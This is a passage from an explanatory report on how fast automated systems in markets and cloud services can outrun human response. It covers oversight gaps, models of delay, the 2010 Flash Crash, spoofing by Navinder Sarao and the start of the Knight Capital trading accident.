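# Why AI-accelerated decision loops in markets, supply chains and social media could outrun human governance

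## Decision loops, response times and the oversight gap

Automated decision loops are computer systems that repeatedly observe a situation, decide what to do, act and observe the result, with little or no human involvement in each pass. They trade shares, reorder stock, set prices and choose which posts people see. Much of this automation is decades old and follows fixed rules. More recently, firms have added artificial intelligence, including large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text so that they can read, write and reason in ordinary language. AI agents are systems, usually built on an LLM, that carry out sequences of actions without anyone approving each step. The worry is that a fault in such a system could do serious damage before the people responsible notice, understand and stop it. Some writers also think such failures could add up to a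 catastrophic loss of human control. Sceptics reply that people have long governed machines faster than themselves by setting limits in advance.

Much of the disagreement is about time, and several different times are easy to confuse.

### Terms

A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor runs a simple decision loop. Every ten seconds, its controller reads the sensor, compares the reading with a target, and opens or shuts the valve. The loop's cycle time, the time one pass takes, is ten seconds. If a dog digs the sensor out of the flower bed at nine in the morning, the sensor reads dry from then on and the valve stays open. At noon, water starts running into the cellar. The time to harm is the time from the start of a fault until the damage is serious or hard to reverse, which in this case is three hours.

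The owner notices puddles at 12:30, suspects a burst pipe, finds the sensor at 13:15 and turns off the water. By 13:30 the flow into the cellar has stopped. The response time includes detecting the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and waiting for the remedy to take effect. Here it is four and a half hours. An oversight gap exists when response time is longer than time to harm, and its size is the difference between them, here an hour and a half.

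The ten-second cycle hardly matters to the outcome. A controller that read its sensor a thousand times a second would have flooded the cellar at the same time, because the damage depends on how fast water leaves the pipe. Likewise, a trading loop may run in microseconds while the losses build up over minutes. A very short cycle time therefore does not prove that nobody could have intervened.

A timer that shuts the valve after thirty minutes, whatever the sensor reads, would have kept the cellar from flooding. Such a timer is a pre-set brake, a rule that automatically slows or stops a process. The owner could also require a button press before each watering, which would put a human "in the loop". Someone who only watches from the window and can interrupt is "on the loop". Approving every action gives up much of the speed that people wanted from the automation. If every house in the street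 has the same controller with the same bad software update, all the valves open together and the street's drain backs up, which one broken sprinkler could not cause. This is correlated behaviour, in which many systems react in the same way to the same signal, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

A recent accident that didn't involve AI illustrates these terms. Google Cloud (2026) reported that an underground cable fault cut the power to one of its British data centres at 06:53 on 20 October 2026. Batteries carried the load until 07:00, and the standby supply began to restore power at 07:54. Time to harm was seven minutes and response time was 61 minutes, a gap of 54 minutes. Diesel generators should have started automatically, but their controller was checking for voltage on the wrong side of an open circuit breaker, found some, and sent no start signal. The same false reading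 blocked the staff's attempt to switch supplies remotely. The designers had allowed about five minutes of battery power, which is plenty for an automatic start but was too little for staff to restore power themselves when that start failed.

### Wiener's two time scales

The idea that people can lose control of a machine simply by being too slow goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common assumption that people can always intervene in a machine they have built. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make eventually, but that understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task, just as a driver may react to what he sees too late to avoid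 hitting a wall.

The argument requires only that machines act faster than people can follow, not that they be more intelligent than people. An off switch is not enough if the owner cannot tell when to use it. Wiener compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles are sound but the patient falls because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. An owner who can stop a machine but doesn't know when to do so is like the patient with ataxia. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does not run at superhuman speed, but the bottles pile up faster than the owner learns of the glut.

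Wiener argued that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. He concluded that human understanding of a machine has to keep pace with the machine's performance, and that where people cannot interfere once an action has started, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. His evidence was thin by later standards. It was mostly fables and analogies, along with checkers programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training, though his argument does not depend on how good those programs were.

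### How quickly each level of governance responds

Five levels of human governance can act on an automated process, and their response times differ by many orders of magnitude.

| Level | What it can do | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Press a stop button, cancel an order | Under a second to minutes |
| Firm | Find the cause, undo a change, shut a service | Minutes to hours |
| Exchange or platform | Halt trading, remove content, cut off a participant | Under a second by pre-set rule, otherwise minutes to hours |
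| Regulator | Investigate, fine, rewrite its rules | Months to years |
| Legislature | Change the law | Years |

An operator can respond no faster than human reaction time allows. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 volunteers press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for equipment delays. The volunteers knew what was coming and had only one possible response. Recognising trouble takes longer. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and compares this with a share-price crash that was over in 25 milliseconds. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 such jumps in 2014 and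 1,461 in 2021 across 100 heavily traded US stocks, each over within 1.5 seconds, though they attribute them more to a momentary shortage of standing orders than to fast traders.

The internet company Cloudflare has published an unusually exact timeline of its response to a failure in an automated system. Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that scores web traffic as human or automated, and a database query regenerates one of the model's configuration files every five minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change in database permissions on 18 November 2025 made the query return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test detected them at 11:31, and staff opened an incident call at 11:35.

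Engineers at first mistook the fault for an attack. Only part of the database had received the change, so some five-minute passes produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The fast loop had therefore disguised the fault as well as spread it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, which added to the confusion. The engineers identified the file as the trigger at 13:37, had a good version in place at 14:30, and declared everything normal at 17:06.

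On 27 February 2026, a fault in the safety filter behind Google's Gemini models followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Google Cloud engineers received their first alert after 17 minutes and restored service after 1 hour and 58 minutes. Both companies have automated monitoring and experienced engineers, so a firm without these would probably be slower.

An exchange or platform takes about as long to act as any other firm when it decides case by case, but it can act far faster when it follows a rule fixed in advance. European law, for instance, requires trading venues to have a mechanism that halts trading after a price falls by a set percentage, as the governance scholars Victor Galaz and Jon Pierre describe in *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (2017).

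Regulators work much more slowly than markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission needed about five months to establish what had caused the Flash Crash, even though it had access to the data. This was partly because faster markets produce more data to sift. Galaz and Pierre cite an estimate by the market-data company Nanex that data from trading at the microsecond level fills a one-terabyte disk about every ten seconds, and more than 2,000 disks in a day.

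Legislation is slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the Act, as amended in 2026, applies generally from 2 August 2026, but its core rules for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The last of those dates is more than seven years after the proposal.

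These are single cases, not averages, and an alarmed parliament can move faster than that. But response times differ so much between levels that the exact figures matter little. Only the operator, the firm and the exchange or platform have much chance of acting while a fast fault is still running. Regulators and legislatures act on the next fault, largely by deciding which brakes must be in place before it starts.

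### Three models of delay

How much a given delay costs depends on how the harm behaves in the meantime.

In the simplest case, harm accrues at a steady rate, and damage equals the rate of loss multiplied by the response time. A fault that costs $1,000 a minute and runs for three hours costs $180,000. This formula can show where a faster response would help most. Cloudflare's outage lasted 182 minutes from the first errors to the main repair. Detection took 3 minutes, engineers took another 126 to become confident of the trigger, and putting the repair in place took 53 more. Instant detection would have prevented less than 2 per cent of the damage. The harm was not really steady, since a workaround at 13:05 relieved some services, but that changes the figure only a little. A firm in this position would gain far more from quicker diagnosis, or from a safe way to undo recent changes before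 anyone has understood them.

Some harms amplify themselves. People who hear a rumour pass it on to others, and falling prices force sales that push prices lower. If such a harm doubles every d minutes and the response takes R minutes, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) before the response takes effect. With a doubling time of ten minutes, it grows 8-fold in half an hour, 64-fold in one hour and 4,096-fold in two hours. The growth factor depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time. If new software halved the doubling time to five minutes and people responded no faster, the harm would grow 4,096-fold in one hour instead of 64-fold, because halving d squares the growth factor.

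The formula also gives the time to harm, which is d × log₂(H) if damage becomes serious once the problem has grown H-fold. For H = 1,000 and a doubling time of ten minutes, this is about 100 minutes, and any slower response leaves an oversight gap. But no real process doubles for ever. A rumour runs out of people who have not heard it, and sellers run out of things to sell. The model therefore describes only the early phase, and its results are meaningless over a regulator's five months.

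In both of these models, a late response is better than none. That may not be true when people or machines keep adjusting a correction as they go. In an old shower, for example, you turn the tap because the water is cold, feel no change, turn it further, and are scalded some seconds later.

Let x be the deviation of some quantity from where it should be. A controller pushes it back with strength k, but works from information that is R minutes old:

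x′(t) = −k · x(t − R)

With no delay, the deviation dies away at any strength k, but with a delay R it does so only while kR is below π/2, about 1.57. At this limit, the deviation swings without growing or shrinking, as in x(t) = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωR) on the right. The two sides agree when ωR = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and ω = k, so kR = π/2. The delay is then a quarter of a full swing, so the push is strongest just as the deviation passes through zero, when no push is needed.

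With k = 0.5 per minute, the stability limit is a delay of 3.14 minutes. A delay of R = 1 minute gives kR = 0.5, so the system is stable. If the deviation has been at 100 for some time when the correction begins, it falls to 50 after one minute and 12.5 after two, overshoots to about −4 shortly before the four-minute mark, and then settles toward zero.

With R = 4 minutes, kR is 2. The deviation falls at the same rate at first and reaches zero after two minutes. But the controller acts on data that are four minutes old, in which the deviation stays positive until minute six, so it keeps pushing for four minutes too long. By then the deviation is −150. The next correction overshoots to about +208 between minutes 13 and 14, and the one after that to about −287 near minute 21. Each swing is about 1.4 times the one before, so it would have been better to leave the original deviation of 100 alone.

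Weaker corrections prevent this. With the same four-minute delay and k = 0.1, kR is 0.4 and the deviation dies away. The maximum stable correction strength is inversely proportional to the delay, so if an organisation is three hours behind events, any correction stronger than about 0.5 per hour produces growing swings. A slow overseer therefore has to make mild corrections or leave the forceful ones to something faster.

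The equation assumes a fixed delay and a controller that neither forecasts nor tracks corrections that have yet to take effect. People can do both, but managers who order goods with long lead times often don't, and their orders swing as a result. The equation also doesn't cover shutting a system down, which involves no repeated adjustment. Restarting a system is riskier. According to Google's account of an earlier outage, on 12 June 2025, which the ticketing-software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty component within 40. In one of the larger regions, however, so many tasks then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all relied on. Cloudflare had a milder version of this problem when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard shortly after the main repair.

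These overloads resemble the growing swings of the equation, though they are not the same thing. In both, a large correction lands all at once on a system whose condition has changed during the wait. After the power failure of October 2026, Google Cloud's engineers deliberately held some services back while storage recovered, then readmitted traffic gradually, which in the model amounts to choosing a small k.

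### Ultrafast finance and the pacing problem

Galaz and Pierre extend Wiener's problem of one owner and one machine to institutions, using algorithmic trading as their case. They single out three properties of modern markets, which are connectivity, speed and what they call hyperfunctionality. Trading platforms now link exchanges, countries and kinds of assets that used to be separate. Trading is also much faster, and they mention a 2011 microchip that could help execute a trade in 740 nanoseconds, roughly 300,000 times faster than Woods and colleagues' volunteers could press a button. Connectivity and speed together produce hyperfunctionality, in which one part of a system does its job so much faster than the rest that it harms the whole. They compare this to an overactive gland, which damages other organs rather than itself.

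The concept is useful because people usually look for governance failure in things that are broken, but a trading algorithm can do exactly what its designers wanted and still leave everyone around it unable to keep up. Galaz and Pierre add that most theories of governance assume that somebody can deliberate, negotiate or command, and a fast market event leaves no time for any of these. They hypothesize that economic governance may therefore be shifting from planning ahead to limiting damage. Their paper is conceptual, with illustrative examples, and does not measure whether the remedies work.

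They sort those remedies into increasing transparency, slowing down and decoupling. Each acts on a different term of the models above. Transparency, such as an audit trail of every order, shortens the response time. Slowing a market down reduces the rate of loss or lengthens the doubling time. Decoupling, such as a halt that cuts one market off from others, limits how far the damage can spread. All meet resistance because speed is profitable. In September 2012 the European Parliament backed a rule that would have required algorithmic traders to keep orders in the market for at least half a second, but negotiators later dropped it.

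That episode is an example of what scholars of law and technology call the pacing problem. The law professor Gary Marchant, in Arizona State University's *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), defines it as the situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". A related idea, the Collingridge dilemma, explains why regulating earlier does not easily solve the problem. Lawmakers can still shape a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

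An oversight gap concerns one running process and the people who might stop it, and can open and close within an hour, whereas the pacing problem concerns rules and whole generations of technology and plays out over years. They are connected because slow lawmaking leaves fast processes without controls, or with controls that fit the previous generation of machines. Liu, who writes about robots, proposes measuring the slower lag in three intervals: how long the effects of a deployment take to become reliably visible, how long it takes to get from a verified signal to a substantive response, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. A new enforceable obligation or a formal regulatory review counts as a substantive response by Liu's standard, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not.

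## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated and published a joint report at the end of September. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its executive summary. There is little dispute about the order of events but much about their cause.

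### E-minis, funds and market makers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that afternoon. The price moves in steps, or ticks, of a quarter of an index point. The exchange settles the difference in cash, so no shares change hands. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, so that gains on the futures offset losses on the shares.

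An exchange-traded fund is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The best-known one tracking the S&P 500 is SPY. Since SPY and the E-mini follow the same index, traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Their trades spread a fall in the E-mini's price from Chicago to the stock exchanges almost at once.

Market makers offer both to buy and to sell throughout the day, and earn the small difference between the two prices. They try to hold little at any time. High-frequency traders often do the same job much faster. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash* that nobody in the E-mini market has a duty to make markets. The market's depth, meaning the quantity of standing orders to buy, protects sellers from bad prices. When depth is low, even a modest sale pushes the price a long way down.

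### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

Investors were nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones index had lost about 2.5 per cent, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Officials identified it to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed, which said it feared that the European crisis would spread to the United States. Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, and the fund company chose the settings. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, a rule that no one would now call AI. The sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had combined manual trading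 with programs that accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose that all other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. Total volume V in minute t is then

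V(t) = B + 0.09 · m · V(t − 1)

If m is 1, volume settles about 10 per cent above B, and if m is 5, it settles about 80 per cent above. Once m exceeds about 11, 0.09 · m is greater than 1 and volume never settles, because more trading brings more selling, which brings more trading. This is only a sketch, since m would vary from minute to minute, but it shows why a cap of 9 per cent is less cautious than it sounds.

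High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. The selling program sped up as volume rose. The E-mini lost about 3 per cent in those four minutes, and SPY fell with it as arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The regulators' staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. Standing buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent. In Senate testimony for the exchange's owner, Duffy (2010) reported that at the end of the decline the price fell 12.75 index points, or about 1.2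 per cent, in roughly half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, without any person deciding to do so. They were applying a pre-set rule called Stop Logic, designed to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The rule paused E-mini trading if such a cascade would have moved the price more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that opens each trading day.

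Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to climb. According to a 2014 draft of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in about 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23 minutes.

Half a second is about twice a simple human reaction time, so nobody could have stopped the last plunge by hand. The fund company's staff had 13 minutes earlier on to cancel the rest of the order, but the program kept selling until about 2:51. Other traders had less information, because the exchange publishes prices and quantities but not who is selling or how much more they intend to sell.

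It is unclear how much the pause contributed to the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had a reputation to defend, argued that the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to supply new orders. The regulators' staffs were more cautious, noting that selling pressure eased somewhat in those five seconds and that buyers returned. The timing is striking, but we can't know what would have happened without the pause, and prices 5 per cent lower might have drawn in buyers anyway. CFTC staff figures reported by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, show that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, while market depth stayed much lower than before. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought that the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee's members warned that five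 seconds could be too short if major news were driving the fall.

### Shares at a penny

While the futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling. At many firms that normally stood ready to buy, trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved beyond set limits. Staff then had to work out whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew altogether, while others went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

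Some market makers had to quote a price at all times. When they did not want to trade, they met this duty with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Once the serious buyers had gone, an order to sell at the best available price could be filled at a stub quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator agreed to cancel all of these trades. But more than 98 per cent of the roughly two billion shares traded in those 20 minutes sold for prices within 10 per cent of their 2:40 levels, and by about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

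The trading pause at the Chicago exchange and the pauses inside individual firms had much the same purpose, but they worked very differently. The exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, kept collecting orders and reopened for everyone at once. The firms stopped separately, which removed buyers from a market where others could still sell. Each pause may have been prudent for the firm that made it, but so many firms reacted to the same price falls in the same way that the market ran short of buyers.

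### Who or what caused it

According to the official report, a large automated sale that ignored price took place in a market already short of buyers. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no single culprit. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that five months of work had produced many impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

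CME Group objected to the emphasis on one customer's order. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the fund company accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. It did more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

The size of the order cannot explain the crash by itself. According to the official figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell, or some 2,600 a minute. After the pause, it sold the other 40,000 or so in less than six minutes, nearly three times as fast, yet the price rose.

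The order's share of volume is a poor measure of its effect, because so much of the volume consisted of traders passing contracts among themselves. Net selling is a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the fund company's 35,000, sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, slightly less than buyers bought. This estimate is rough, because some of those buyers bought only because prices had fallen, but it suggests that the order was the largest single contribution to the imbalance.

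Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They had confidential records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. From over 15,000 accounts, they selected those that traded regularly but held only small positions, both during the day and at its end. They classed the 16 most active of these as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. The 16 accounted for about 34 per cent of volume on the three days before the crash.

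The researchers then related the change in each group's holdings, y, to the change in price, p, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ · Δy(t − 1) + δ · y(t − 1) + Σ βᵢ · Δp(t − i) + ε(t)

The sum runs over the current second and the previous 20, with price changes measured in ticks, and ε is the part of the trading that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient δ measures how quickly a group gets rid of its holdings. In the 2014 draft it was −0.005 for High Frequency Traders, meaning they shed half a per cent of their holdings each second and so about half in 140 seconds. β₀ measures how a group's trading responds to a price change in the same second. High Frequency Traders traded in the direction of the price, buying about 32 more contracts in a second when it rose by a tick than when it stood still. Market Makers, who were slower, traded against the price and bought about 14 fewer.

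If High Frequency Traders had changed their habits during the crash, these coefficients should have changed too. Only one changed by a statistically significant amount while prices fell, whereas the Market Makers' coefficients clearly shifted. Both groups were also too small to absorb the excess selling, since their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts and the imbalance between sellers and buyers was about 30,000.

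The fastest traders may have done harm even though they behaved normally. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34 per cent of all sales that filled a standing buy order, but 55 per cent of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a tick. In a deep market, this selling makes the price move only slightly sooner than it would have anyway, but when buyers are scarce it can speed up a fall. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore wrote in 2014 that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The published version of 2017 is milder and stresses that these traders did not change their trading pattern. The statistics fit either wording because they show how holdings and prices moved together, but not which caused the other to move. Other researchers are unlikely ever to check the work independently because the data are confidential and the CFTC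 cut off academic access after the first results appeared.

Kirilenko and colleagues cite research on other possible causes. Work by Menkveld and Yueshen suggests that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash, and a paper by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal order flow in the hours before it.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. This was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash, according to Miedema and Lynch in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'*.

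The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had adapted off-the-shelf software to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, a little above the lowest asking price. The software moved the orders whenever the market moved, so that other traders could see them but would rarely fill them. On 6 May he allegedly ran it for more than two hours before the plunge, with close to $200 million of orders putting downward pressure on the price. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the US government put his earnings that day at almost $900,000.

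Sarao's fake orders may have helped to scare off buyers, but there are good reasons to doubt they were the main cause of the crash. They amounted to about a twentieth of the fund company's sale. The CFTC also alleged that he used the same program on over 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015, and only one of those days is remembered for a crash of this kind. In his plea, he admitted to thousands of spoof orders and at least $12.8 million in illicit gains, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. He served four months in jail, and in 2020 a judge added a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) lists the reasons for leniency, including his autism diagnosis and his help to prosecutors in other cases. His contribution to the crash was still much debated when he was sentenced,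 according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

### Thirty-six minutes and ten years

The E-mini fell and recovered in 36 minutes, but the official responses took longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the dates of the official reports.

| Response | Date | Time after the sell order began |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in the E-mini | 6 May 2010 | 13 minutes 28 seconds |
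| Preliminary report | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| Final report | 30 September 2010 | 147 days |
| Advisory committee's recommendations | 18 February 2011 | 9 months |
| Criminal complaint against Sarao | 11 February 2015 | 4 years 9 months |
| Guilty plea | 9 November 2016 | 6 years 6 months |
| Sentence | 28 January 2020 | 9 years 8 months |

The final report took nearly 6,000 times as long as the crash itself. The delay made no difference to the crash, because prices had recovered long before the report came out. It also didn't hold up every reform, since the SEC announced trading halts for individual S&P 500 shares soon after the preliminary report.

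The delay did matter in Sarao's case. He admitted to spoofing until at least April 2014, and the CFTC alleged that he was still spoofing in April 2015, two weeks before his arrest. A court has time to stop a fraud that lasts years but not a fault that lasts minutes, even when both affect the same market on the same afternoon.

### Microsecond races and sub-second jumps

The crash was slow compared with the speed of the machines involved. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how fast trading firms compete for the same opportunity in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. When the S&P 500 future moves in Chicago, for example, prices of related shares and funds elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast firms race to trade at the old prices, while whoever posted those prices races to cancel them. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the researchers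 obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares. Their sample covered 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and, according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contained 2.2 billion messages.

The winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The fastest human reaction to a signal takes more than 20,000 times as long. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had a race about once a minute, and races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

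This speed produced no crash. The average race was worth about £2, and the researchers estimated that the races cost other investors about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or some $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The harm builds up steadily over years, so regulators have plenty of time to deal with it. One remedy is to replace continuous trading with auctions at very short intervals, in which arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. The researchers estimated that designs that ended the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

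Sudden jumps in share prices are a more worrying product of fast trading. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, describes a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds. The paper, revised in 2013, reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent, within a second and a half. The pattern of these jumps changed at the shortest durations, which the group took as a sign of a market phase in which machines trade only with other machines.

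A price jump may be too brief for people to react to, but that does not show that machines caused it by reacting to one another. If there are few standing orders, a single large order can use them up in milliseconds, even when a person sent it. Henrichs and colleagues later found that momentary shortages of orders explain such jumps better than fast traders do. The half-second plunge in the E-mini also fits this explanation, since 1,100 contracts were enough to move the price by more than 1 per cent.

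High-frequency traders' tendency to steady a sudden price move seems to depend on how widely it spreads. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that these traders, on average, absorbed other people's orders when one share moved sharply, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several did so at once. Many shares moved sharply together on 6 May, which suggests that high-frequency traders could not be relied on to steady the market that day.

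Small jumps may have become more common. Henrichs and colleagues counted nearly three times as many in 2021 as in 2014, but two years are too few to establish a trend. A second-long jump in one share is also a much smaller event than a fall across the whole market.

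## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: a firm that could not stop its own software

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in Jersey City, handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. It owned the faulty program, the servers it ran on and the connection to the market, but still took about 45 minutes to stop it. In the Flash Crash two years earlier, nobody had been in charge of everything that went wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, gives the fullest account of Knight's accident. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

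### Old code on the eighth server

The program was a router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

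In 2012 Knight wrote router code to handle small investors' orders under a new programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code was meant to replace Power Peg. Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg, to mark orders for the new code. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required anyone to.

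At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, the day the programme began, an internal system started sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this never reached the router. From 212 parent orders, the router produced millions of child orders and over 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, which it would have to buy back.

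Other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. SEC chair Mary Schapiro, in a statement excerpted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), credited trading halts introduced after the Flash Crash with limiting the damage. But most of the trades stood, and cancellations covered only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*.

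### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight lost about $460 million over 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. If it had lost money at a steady rate, stopping the router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and after five minutes to about $51 million.

The time to harm depends on how large a loss counts as serious. Knight's revenue in the second quarter was $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), whose headline gives the firm's first estimate of the loss. At its average rate of loss, the router lost a quarter's revenue in 28 minutes. If that counts as serious harm, the oversight gap was about 17 minutes. A lower threshold would make the gap longer.

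The figure of $170,000 a second is only an average. Knight built up shares and debts that it did not want, and its loss depended on the prices at which it later got rid of them. The build-up was also uneven. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reports that trading across the New York exchange was only 12 per cent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level. The first few minutes therefore probably cost less than $10 million each and the later ones more, so a quick stop would have saved even more than the simple formula suggests.

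### Where the 45 minutes went

There is no public minute-by-minute record of Knight's response like the one Cloudflare published, but the known times allow a rough division.

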